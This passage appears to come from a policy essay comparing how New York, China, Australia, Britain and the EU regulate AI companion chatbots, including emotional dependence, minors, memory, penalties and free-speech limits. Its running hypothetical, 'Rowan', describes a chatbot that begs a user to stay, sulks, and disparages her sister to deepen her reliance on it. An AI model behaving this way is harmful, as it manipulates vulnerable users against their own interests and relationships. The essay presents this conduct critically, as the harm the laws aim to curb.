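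New York's rule on past confidences would prevent a chatbot from asking, "Did you make up with Maya after the fight you told me about on Tuesday?" Questions like this make a companion feel like a friend. But the rule also covers facts that protect the child. If a boy mentions a nut allergy on Monday, the chatbot may not take it into account when he asks for a biscuit recipe on Wednesday. It also may not use what he said about suicide in an earlier conversation. California exempts information needed to keep a child safe from its definition of memory, but New York's statute has no such exception. The omission is probably the statute's worst flaw, and the attorney general should address it in the regulations.

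Fox Rothschild, a law firm, points out that other states' companion laws require "reasonable measures", while New York prohibits the features outright. Because a language model's replies vary and no filter catches everything, a company that trained and tested its chatbot carefully could still violate New York's law the first time an "I'm so sorry" got through.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, restitution and any profits from the violation. The statute does not specify whether violations are counted by sentence, child or feature. If they are counted by sentence, a thousand sentences could lead to a fine of up to $25 million. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which for some companies would be worse than the fine. Contract terms that waive this liability are void.

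Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. The first draft would have let injured people sue for punitive damages. If a chatbot had encouraged self-harm, courts would have presumed that it contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. Under the final version, families have to rely on the state or bring an ordinary lawsuit.

The bans protect every user unless the company has established, by an acceptable method, that the user is an adult. Typing in an adult's date of birth is not enough, so the law will affect adults too.

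### The objection that the law catches ordinary assistants

The Business Council, which represents employers in New York, opposed the bill as too broad. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, it argued that the definition would include homework tools, language-learning apps, shopping assistants and coding assistants, and that the bill "would effectively ban minors from accessing" useful technology. It contrasted the bill with the state's first companion law, which covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship.

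Some of this criticism is out of date. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* dates the memo to 9 May 2026, and legislators amended the bill into its final form on 1 June, according to FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026). The memo attacked a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I", "my" or "me", and the private right to sue, neither of which is in the final law. The amendments also exempted chatbots for research and technical assistance, provided they can't respond on other topics.

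Legislators replaced the term "advanced chatbot" with "covered AI companion" but barely changed the definition, which still includes any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". ChatGPT clearly qualifies. The research exemption might cover a tutoring app that can discuss only algebra, but it would not cover one that can also chat about a pupil's weekend.

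The bill's sponsors, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Alex Bores, have mostly defended its purpose. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Gonzalez said it puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children" and that AI companies had profited from offering chatbots to underage consumers. Bores called it "the strongest law in the country protecting children from predatory AI algorithms". In these statements, neither sponsor explains why a shopping assistant needs the same rules as Replika.

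A better reply is that children confide in ordinary assistants. Yanes cites a June 2026 RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A law limited to dedicated companion apps would miss most of these young people. The law's scope is therefore defensible, even though the Business Council is right about what it covers.

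The Council's claim that the law amounts to a ban on minors is exaggerated. A chatbot can explain photosynthesis, correct an essay and refer a child to a crisis line without expressing feelings or opinions. But companies may find it cheaper to exclude minors than to build such a chatbot and risk $25,000 for each violation. Character.AI closed its open-ended chat to minors even though no such law required it to.

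The list of features causes more trouble than the definition. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told LaCasse that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A rule against telling children "I love you" could sensibly apply to every chatbot, but a rule against saying "I like the second one more" makes much less sense for a homework assistant than for a companion app. New York applies both rules to both kinds of product.

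### Congress, federal pressure and the First Amendment

The states have acted largely because Congress has not. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would ban AI companions for minors. But a year later, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI".

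President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI themselves. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes his December 2025 executive order, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous rules. An executive order can't override state law as an act of Congress can, so companies still have to comply with the companion laws unless a court blocks them. The order also proposed a national law that would override many state AI laws but leave state protections for children in place. Companion laws that mainly protect minors therefore seem less at risk than most state AI laws.

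The order instructs the task force to argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce and violate the First Amendment. New York's legislators seem to have anticipated the commerce argument, since S9051B does not apply when the user is physically outside the state. A company could still object that it has to build a separate chatbot for New Yorkers, but states often impose local requirements on national businesses.

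The First Amendment is the greater threat to S9051B. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, a law that permits "the second ending is clearer" but prohibits "I like the second one more" regulates speech by its content. Courts usually require such a law to be precise and strongly justified. New York would have good arguments for its bans on sexual material and on encouraging suicide, and probably for barring a chatbot from falsely telling a child that it is human. The bans on opinions and undefined flattery would be much harder to defend, since there is little direct evidence that either harms children. If a court struck those down, a severability clause would keep the rest of the law in force.

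New York could answer that it is regulating a product's design. Judge Conway's ruling in the Character.AI case gives that argument some support, though it doesn't bind other courts.

California's 2026 law is easier to defend than New York's. Its risk assessments, audits and time limits mostly concern how a company runs its product, and it requires reasonable measures, while New York's law requires perfection. California's bans on romance and on chatbots claiming to have emotions could still face a free-speech challenge. In September, Parsons predicted that groups would sue if states passed more restrictive AI laws that came close to limiting First Amendment rights, and Hochul signed such a law six weeks later.

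## China's rules on emotional attachment

China forbids companies to make adults emotionally dependent on a chatbot. It also requires companies to remind adults that they are talking to a machine, which is their main protection under American state laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa, a Tokyo law firm, has published a Japanese translation (2026) of all 32 articles.

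State media justified the Measures largely by pointing to young people. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. But most of the Measures apply to users of any age.

### Which services the Measures cover

Article 2 of the Measures covers AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer sustained emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research only if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction, so a companion that a company calls a work assistant is still covered.

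The word "sustained" is difficult to apply. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that the Measures cover long-term companionship but not a one-off customer-service chat. Many conversations fall between the two, and the Measures don't specify how much confiding in an ordinary assistant would count as sustained. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told the *National Business Daily* that people also disagree about what counts as emotional interaction (*New Rules on Human-Like AI Take Effect*, 2026, title translated).

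The Measures apply to services offered to the public within China. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* concluded from similar wording in the draft that it did not cover products aimed at overseas users. Chinese companies can therefore apparently give their separate overseas apps a different character.

It is less certain whether the Measures apply to foreign providers serving users in China. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely that they reach offshore companies. Jia and Long (2026), also of Han Kun, thought the draft could be read as covering services offered into China from abroad. Latham & Watkins' reading seems stronger because, as the firm points out, China's earlier rules on generative AI expressly cover foreign providers, while the Measures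 don't mention them.

### Duties towards every user

Article 8 contains the central ban. Companies may not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships, according to the Chinese wording given in the *Economic Information Daily*'s *New Rules on Human-Like AI Interaction Take Effect* (2026, title translated). In the Chinese, only a comma separates the last two phrases, so it is unclear whether a company breaks the rule by causing dependence alone. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats dependence and damage to relationships as alternatives, while City-Yuwa's translation treats them as parts of the same offence. Under City-Yuwa's reading, a company could defend itself by showing that a dependent user still sees her friends as often as before.

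Article 8 also bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Under Article 10, companies may not make it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence.

Under these rules Rowan could still tell Ines that it loved her, because China hasn't banned romance between adults and chatbots. Saying that her sister never really listens would be riskier, since it might damage a real relationship. "Stay ten more minutes" would probably break Article 19, which requires an easy way out and forbids companies from prolonging the conversation to obstruct a user's exit. When a user asks to leave, whether by button, spoken command or keyword, the service must stop promptly. Like California's rule on breaks, this one has good experimental support. A company might argue, though, that Ines's message about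 ringing her sister in the morning wasn't a request to exit.

Article 18 requires a reminder to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. This applies to all users, although Latham & Watkins list it as a duty towards those who show signs of dependence. Signs of dependence trigger a different warning, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. Like New York's reminders, this warning would give Ines no new information.

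The rules on emergencies are stronger. Article 12 requires companies to collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact when users register. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a major financial loss, the company must intervene and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact. Most American companion chatbot laws require only a referral to a crisis service.

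Users can also copy and delete their chat histories. Companies need separate consent to train models on conversations that contain sensitive personal information. Duan and colleagues expect this to force changes on companies that currently train on conversations unless users opt out. The consent rule would cover an account of Ines's medical history, but it might not cover her complaint about her old boss.

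### Children and older people

Article 14 bars companies from offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or another virtual intimate relationship. Parents can't waive the ban. Other human-like services may still accept minors, but children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent. It is unclear whether a devoted "best friend" counts as an intimate relationship, and the answer may matter more to many teenagers than the ban on partners.

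Companies must identify minors by effective means and switch them to a minor mode that limits their time and regularly reminds them of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. Users can appeal if a company wrongly classes them as minors.

The Measures encourage the use of companions by older people but require extra care from providers, who must display the risks prominently, give guidance on healthy use and respond promptly to questions and calls for help. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, according to Just Security, and more than half of them live in homes their children have left. Banning companions for this group would have taken comfort away from many people who have few other sources of it.

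### One provider's path through the safety assessment

Suppose that a start-up in Hangzhou makes Rowan. Before launching the app, it has to carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the internet regulator of Zhejiang province. The report covers:

- safety measures and the handling of training data;
- how the company detects and responds to users in crisis;
- the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the app;
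- protections for minors and older people;
- complaints, and the correction of earlier safety problems.

The company also has to register its algorithm under older rules, and app stores must check its paperwork before listing the app.

Companies must assess any covered service at launch, however few users it has. Rowan's maker must assess the app again when it adds a new companion feature, makes a major technical change, or reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provincial regulator reviews the assessment reports each year. It can order a company that skipped an assessment to do one by a deadline, and can inspect its premises if necessary.

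Although the law is about attachment, Just Security notes that the assessment has no separate category for dependence, which would appear only indirectly, for example in the figures on hours of use. Those figures can't show whether a user is lonely and withdrawing from friends or enjoys long role-playing games.

If Rowan's maker then breaks the Measures, regulators apply any penalty that another law provides. If no other law provides one, they can issue a warning or public criticism, set a deadline for correction and suspend new registrations. If the company refuses to comply or the violation is serious, they can order it to stop the service and also fine it RMB 10,000 to 100,000. The fine rises to RMB 100,000 to 200,000 if the violation endangers users' lives or health and causes harm.

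The maximum fine under the Measures is RMB 200,000 (about $30,000), only slightly more than New York can seek for a single violation of its new law, so reports of heavy fines are misleading. Penalties under other laws, such as those on personal data, can be much larger. But for most companion companies, an order to stop operating is a greater threat than a fine. A popular app could earn back RMB 200,000 quickly, but if regulators shut it down, it would earn nothing and lose its users to competitors.

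### From the December draft to the final text

The regulator published a draft for public comment on 27 December 2025. Singer and Sheehan warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026) that the draft could impose significant new compliance burdens on chatbot makers. The final text is lighter in most respects but stricter about virtual partners for children.

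| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with users | Sustained emotional interaction only, with listed exclusions |
| Detecting dependence | Companies assess users' emotions and level of dependence | Companies identify safety risks and warn users who seem dependent |
| Suicidal users | A human takes over the conversation | The company intervenes, with no required human takeover |
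| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services under 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives or other specific people close to them | No such ban |
| After two hours | A prompt to pause use | A reminder to watch the time |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all conversation data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information in conversations |
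| Fines | None of its own | RMB 10,000 to 200,000 |

Under the draft, a 75-year-old widow couldn't have used a companion that imitated her late husband, and a company couldn't have sold her one that imitated a son who rarely calls. The final text allows both. Some people clearly want this comfort, but the products could also exploit older users' trust in their families.

Under the draft, the assessment would also have covered compliance with nearly all the service rules, including those on dependence. The final text replaced this with the narrower list that Rowan's maker has to follow.

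### The characters withdrawn in July

Millions of Chinese users had built companions inside general-purpose chatbots, where they could give a character a name, a personality and a voice. The companies called these characters "agents", a word that elsewhere usually means AI that carries out tasks. Tencent removed them from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. On 15 July, ByteDance removed them from Doubao and Alibaba removed them from Qwen. Doubao and Qwen are the two largest consumer AI apps in China, with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March.

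The Measures didn't order these removals, but the timing makes the rules by far the most likely reason. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also attributes the removals to the rules, though Doubao's notice mentioned only a product adjustment. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, gives a plausible explanation in *How Human-Like Interaction Services Are Changing* (*Southern Metropolis Daily*, 2026, title translated). In Zhang's account, users had made so many characters that the companies couldn't check whether each apparent work tool had become an emotional companion, so they closed the whole feature. In *Human-Like AI Services Must Not Cross Red Lines* (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026, title translated), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University connects the removals with the characters'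 long-term memory and assigned roles. Commercial motives may also have contributed, since Doubao had begun charging for some features in late June, with an emphasis on office work.

The ordinary assistants remained available, and users can still confide in them. ByteDance also directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated character app. Maoxiang's mode for minors offers only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers, according to a *Beijing Daily* investigation cited by Just Security. But Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July states only that the app "may" require age verification, and children can register with an adult's identity or phone number.

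For some users the loss was severe. Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, told the Associated Press that losing him was "like we were forced to be separated by our parents" (ABC News, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, 2026). Others deleted the apps in protest, tried to recreate their partners elsewhere from saved chats, or urged people to call the authorities. On the social network Rednote, people mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents of young children were relieved.

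Doubao announced the closure on 3 July, twelve days in advance, and let users retrieve their data until 15 October. The Measures require advance notice where possible but set no minimum period. This is a serious omission in rules based on the idea that people become deeply attached to chatbots, because a sudden closure may do the most harm to the people the rules are meant to protect.

### Enforcement so far

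Regulators were already acting against dedicated apps before July. In April and May, reporters from the *Southern Metropolis Daily* found that several apps let users skip the youth mode with one tap and offered sexualised characters. After the newspaper published its findings, a district regulator in Hangzhou had EchoMe withdrawn from sale, and it was still unavailable to download on 21 July. Another, MoMood, suspended its service on 21 May. When the reporters tested it again in July, it asked users under 18 for a guardian's details and offered them only English practice or emotional counselling.

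Compliance was patchy after the Measures took effect. The app Miaowu had added identity checks, but the reporters still found sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl, and a storyline about dating a younger sister. On 20 July the national regulator announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. The campaign covers AI characters that produce suggestive content, and its second phase includes checking whether apps' modes for minors work, according to the newspaper's follow-up report (2026).

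According to the regulator's notice of 2 September 2026, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 2,400 websites and apps in a campaign against the misuse of AI. Most of the notice's examples involve fake disaster footage, face-swapping and similar abuses. Only one involves AI characters, whose profiles or conversations on four platforms contained pornography or other material harmful to minors. The notice doesn't mention the Measures or emotional dependence, so its totals aren't evidence that regulators are enforcing the ban on dependence. A commentator quoted in the *Southern Metropolis Daily* says 14,000 AI characters were removed in Shanghai, but doesn't say how many were companions.

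### The argument over protecting adults

Just Security argues for treating dependence as a risk at every age. A chatbot can harm someone by encouraging dependence even if it never mentions suicide or pretends to be human, and American laws offer adults little protection against this. There is good reason to accept the argument in part. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, which linked warm chatbots to signs of dependence, involved only adults. Adults can be lonely too, and a newly widowed pensioner may be more vulnerable than a teenager with plenty of friends.

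However, the same trial found no measurable average harm from warmth, so the evidence supports rules against particular tactics better than it supports an open-ended ban on dependence. Zhang Linghan warns that companies have no numerical standard for deciding when a user has become dependent or when a human should step in. A company can therefore remove every character, as Doubao did, or do very little and hope regulators agree with its judgement.

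The Measures also classify vulnerable people crudely. Dong and Wang (2026), in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal, criticise them for relying on a single standard and propose taking mental condition into account. This would direct protection towards the people most likely to need it, including adults in their thirties, whom the rules for children and pensioners do not cover. However, companies would first have to find out which users were depressed or bereaved.

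The most serious objection is about surveillance. The final text no longer requires companies to assess every user's emotions, but they can hardly notice dependence or a suicide risk without analysing private conversations. They must protect users' privacy while doing so, but the Measures don't specify how. Companies must also keep network logs as the law requires, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is one of the bodies enforcing the Measures. Contacting relatives can also be dangerous. A woman who confides in a chatbot because her husband is violent may have named him as her emergency contact, and the Measures make no exception for such cases.

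Article 8 makes this worse by also banning content that incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that it considers hostile) or violates "socialist core values". A companion could comfort a user who had lost her job, but would have to be careful if she blamed the government. These bans resemble those in China's other AI rules. The provisions on dependence would work without them, so another country could copy the right to an easy exit without the censorship.

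Xin (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, attributes the disagreement to different ideas of what the law should protect. Her comparison is based on the Chinese draft. In her account, American law lets users decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervenes mainly in extreme cases such as suicide, while China regards users as vulnerable and also wants to protect their existing social relationships. Her description of American law fits New York's first companion law better than its second.

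Many Chinese users suspect a less benevolent motive. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that the government bans any virtual app that keeps women from having children. The suspicion is understandable given China's falling birth rate, but the Measures give it only limited support, because adults may still have virtual partners. Song's own experience is a stronger objection. She relied on AI for patient company when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and had no friends her own age there. The Measures provide warnings and an emergency contact for people in her position, but nothing to replace a companion that its maker withdraws.

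## Duties of care in Australia, Britain and the European Union

A duty of care requires a company to work out in advance how its product could hurt people, reduce those risks by whatever means it thinks best, and justify its choices to a regulator. China's ban on inducing dependence, by contrast, gives companies a result to avoid but little guidance on how to avoid it. Australia passed a duty-of-care law in November 2026. Britain has had one since 2023, though it doesn't cover many chatbots, and the European Commission has proposed similar duties for chatbots that children can use.

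### How a duty of care works

Suppose Rowan's maker decides to admit 15-year-olds. It first carries out a risk assessment to determine who will use the app, what could go wrong and how badly. Staff might run several hundred test conversations in which a teenager says goodnight, and find that in a third of them Rowan responds with pleas to stay.

The company then has to reduce the risk, usually by changing the design. It could retrain the model to accept a goodbye, or have the app close the conversation after one. Once the new version is out, the company has to keep monitoring it, because teenagers do things that testers didn't think of. If complaints show that Rowan now sulks the next morning instead, the assessment is out of date and the company has to repeat the process. A regulator can ask to see all this, judge whether the precautions were good enough, and seek a penalty if they weren't.

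A company breaches a duty of care by being careless. One bad reply is evidence against the company, but not necessarily a breach if it took reasonable precautions. Under New York's 2026 law, by contrast, a company is at fault the first time its chatbot says a forbidden "I'm so sorry" to a child. A company that knew users were dropping their friends and did nothing could be liable under a duty of care even if its chatbot never used a forbidden phrase.

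A duty of care suits language models, because their replies vary, and it suits the problem of dependence, which builds up over weeks of individually harmless messages. The drawback is that a company can't be sure in advance that it has done enough, and outsiders can't easily tell either. A parent with a screenshot can show that a chatbot broke a list of rules, but only a regulator with access to a company's files can show that its risk assessment was shoddy.

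### Australia's codes for AI companions

Australia first regulated companion chatbots through codes drafted by industry bodies, which the online-safety regulator, eSafety, registers and enforces. The codes that cover AI companions date from September 2025 and took effect on 9 March 2026. They require companies to keep children away from sexually explicit material and material about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, if necessary by checking users' ages. A company that ignores the codes risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

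The codes mainly concern types of material. They apply to a companion that describes sex to a 13-year-old, but they don't restrict Rowan's "I hate it when you go". According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), an official review made a wider criticism, concluding that Australia's framework, world-leading when it began in 2015, had failed to keep up with changes online.

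### The Digital Duty of Care

*Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported the passage of Australia's new law on 25 November. The Senate voted 36 to 23 for it and the House of Representatives 97 to 43, according to *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law* (Faisal, 2026). Anyone who runs a covered service must take appropriate action, as far as reasonably practicable, to give Australians a safe online environment. "Reasonably practicable" comes from workplace-safety law, where it means weighing a danger against the cost and difficulty of removing it.

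Faisal lists the covered services as including social media, messaging, games, search engines, app stores and any service that generates material using AI. A chatbot that talks privately to one user is therefore covered. Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care*, a law firm's summary of the September draft, adds that companies must carry out comprehensive risk assessments, report publicly on safety and offer whatever user controls the minister requires.

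The draft had no rule specifically about attachment to chatbots. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed one. The government accepted it after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called stories of people naming a chatbot as their best friend "a huge wake up call", and the House passed the amended bill on 28 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which relies on the *Guardian*, the amendment covers "material or conduct that simulates emotional intimacy" if it also "encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships".

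Both conditions have to be met. A maths assistant that a boy depends on every evening doesn't meet both, because it isn't simulating intimacy. Neither does a companion that tells a girl it loves her and then encourages her to go to football practice, because it isn't replacing anybody. If Ines were 15, Rowan would probably meet both conditions, because it tells her it loves her and then criticises the sister she was about to ring. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* confirms that the amendment doesn't stop children from using chatbots, so the headline of TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* is exaggerated.

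The words "in place of human relationships" may be the hardest part to enforce. Researchers have struggled to show that companion chatbots displace friends, and a regulator would have to show that a particular product encouraged it. The best evidence would probably be remarks in the conversations, like the one about the sister, rather than measurements of how often children see their friends.

The vagueness of the bill's terms came up in the Senate. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examines the clarity of the main duty, then devotes about 14 pages to the definitions of harm. It discusses three paragraphs of the definition of material harmful to children individually, as well as the exclusions for public-health, public-interest and religious material. Two terms that matter for chatbots, "emotional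 intimacy" and "dependence", have no settled meaning even among researchers. Researchers measure dependence with several different questionnaires, so a company trying to comply could reasonably ask which one to use.

TechRadar reports that critics called the plan an "Orwellian" system of censorship. The charge has some force against a law that requires companies to guard against loosely defined harmful material, but less against the chatbot amendment, which concerns how a product treats a child and leaves people free to discuss any subject.

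Reports differ on the maximum penalty. Mills (2026), in *AI Emotional Dependence Ban for Kids Passes in Australia*, puts it at A$109.2 million for a corporation that breaches the overarching duty, while Faisal reports 5% of global turnover. Both could be right if the law, like many similar ones, applies whichever is greater. The percentage would then set the maximum only for companies with a turnover above about A$2.2 billion, such as OpenAI. The fixed sum is enough to ruin a small companion chatbot company, and is more than Character.AI's whole business sold for in bankruptcy.

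The vote in November did not by itself require any company to change its chatbot, because an Australian bill also needs royal assent, and the government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), has a separate clause on when its provisions take effect. The older codes remain important in the meantime.

The bill's research provisions have received less notice but could be very useful for overseeing companions. They cover "sock puppet" identities, which are invented accounts that let a tester see what a service does to a user. A tester could pose as a lonely 14-year-old for two months and record how a companion's behaviour changes, which would probably reveal more than company reports.

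### Why Britain's Online Safety Act misses some chatbots

Britain's duty of care under the Online Safety Act depends on how a chatbot works. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the Act covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share content, but mostly excludes those that only talk to their users.

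Rowan, as described so far, would fall outside the Act. Adding a live web search would bring it under the Act, although searching the web does not affect whether Rowan begs Ines to stay. Parliament wrote the Act with social networks and search engines in mind, and the boundary makes sense for those services. However, it has already caused practical problems. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

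The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government a power to close this gap. On 8 December the government opened a consultation, running until 26 January 2027, on how to use the power. It plans to lay regulations before Parliament later in 2027. The proposals also cover image, video and audio generators and AI tools that act on a user's behalf. Companies would have to assess how likely their services are to produce illegal content and reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could fine companies that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

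The consultation concerns only illegal content. This includes child sexual abuse material and messages that encourage or assist suicide, so the change would cover the gravest allegations in the American lawsuits. It would not cover most of the behaviour that distinguishes companion chatbots. A chatbot can legally flatter a teenager, tell her that nobody else understands her, pretend to be lonely and plead with her to stay, so Rowan's maker could fully meet its new duty without changing that night's conversation.

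### What an "intimate functionality" might be

A separate British plan from June 2026 would bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) describes romantic companions as chatbots designed to simulate sexual relationships or roleplay. The government expected to bring the whole package, including the social media ban, to Parliament before Christmas and to have the protections in force in spring 2027. The plan has no legal force until Parliament approves the necessary rules.

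The announcement doesn't define "intimate functionalities". If the term covers only features built for sexually explicit interaction, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may all fall outside the plan. McStay cites a criticism by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, that the plan targets content and neglects design.

IEEE 7014.1-2026, a standard on emulated empathy (the appearance of caring without the feeling), offers a way to fill the gap. Its 29 recommendations cover subjects including sycophancy, emotional entanglement, unhealthy relationships and the protection of children. McStay proposes treating emulated empathy itself as the intimate functionality.

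A regulator could apply this definition to individual behaviours. When Rowan tells a teenager that it has been lonely since lunchtime, it displays an emotion it doesn't have. If it replied, "You sound worried about the interview. Shall we go through some likely questions?", it would be responding to her emotion without pretending to share it. The distinction works equally well for companion apps and ChatGPT, whether or not the conversation is sexual.

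However, McStay also writes that every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm has emulated empathy. If Parliament barred under-18s from anything with that property, it would repeat New York's difficulty with "I'm so sorry about your dog". The definition would work better for deciding which chatbots need some protections for children, with the strength of the duty depending on what the empathy is for. Ordinary warmth might require only the standard's opening notice and a label on replies that offer simulated support. Parliament could reserve outright restrictions for designs that use apparent feelings to keep a child talking or to set the chatbot above friends and family.

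Labels alone would probably achieve little. In the Bangor survey, 77% of teenage users already knew that AI cannot feel, so most would learn nothing from a notice, though it might help the rest. The 7% whom McStay describes as withdrawing into these relationships are more worrying. Steering distressed users towards human help, as the standard advises, seems more likely to benefit them than a label.

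The standard is voluntary. It would affect British companies only if the government or Ofcom referred to it in a code, in guidance or in contracts for public services.

### What the EU's AI Act already requires

The EU's AI Act is a general law on AI systems, and two of its articles matter most for companions. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain practices. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the techniques materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A parallel ban covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

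Rowan's plea could well count as manipulative, and it changes what Ines does. But ten minutes' lost sleep is not significant harm, so a regulator would have to show that months of such pleas had significantly harmed her. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, count serious damage to psychological health as significant harm. In practice, however, the significant-harm test often excludes psychological harms, according to BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), and uncertainty about which practices qualify as manipulative weakens the ban further. Article 5 carries severe penalties for extreme cases, and regulators could not use it to set everyday standards for how chatbots behave.

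Article 50 requires companies to design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty has applied since August 2026. It doesn't require repeated reminders. The company behind Rowan could argue that Ines needs no notice because she created Rowan herself. Companies must also tell people when a system infers their emotions from biometric data. That could apply to a companion that infers a user's mood from their voice, but not to one that infers it from typed messages.

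The EU's Digital Services Act also imposes a duty of care for children. Article 28 requires online platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security (Galissaire 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Under the Act, an online platform is broadly a service that makes users' content available to the public, so a private conversation with a chatbot usually isn't covered, much as in Britain.

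### Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, COM(2026) 681, on 17 September 2026 to fill this gap. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state. It would protect everyone under 18 and cover any provider whose service people in the EU can use, wherever the company is based, according to the German media-law scholar Dreyer in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. Dreyer notes that the draft deals almost entirely with the design of services. National governments have traditionally judged which content is fit for children, since this reflects national culture. By regulating features such as default settings and notifications, the Commission can instead rely on the EU's power over the single market.

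Article 14 has separate categories for AI companions and general conversational chatbots, but imposes the same duties on both. Roeingh (2026) finds in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the distinction has little legal significance. That seems a strength, since companies can't avoid the duties by calling a companion an assistant.

Under Article 14(1)(a), a provider must avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Over months, such messages might lead a child to rely more on the chatbot and less on other people.

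The rule is wider than Australia's in one respect, because a regulator wouldn't have to show that the chatbot replaced human relationships. The regulator could also act before a child became dependent, as long as dependence was likely. But the rule doesn't ban friendly chatbots, and it is considerably milder than what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, she said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

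Roeingh worries that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although much agreeable and humanlike behaviour comes from training. This gap may matter less than Roeingh fears. If training produces clingy behaviour that the law forbids, the company has to change the training or suppress the behaviour, and a duty of care is supposed to leave that choice to the company.

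Under Article 14(1)(b), a chatbot may not by default use information from a minor's earlier conversations, or any analysis of them, in later ones, except where safety requires it. If the rule did not cover analysis, a company could delete a girl's messages but keep a note that she is anxious and responds well to reassurance. The draft gives as its reason that persistent memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

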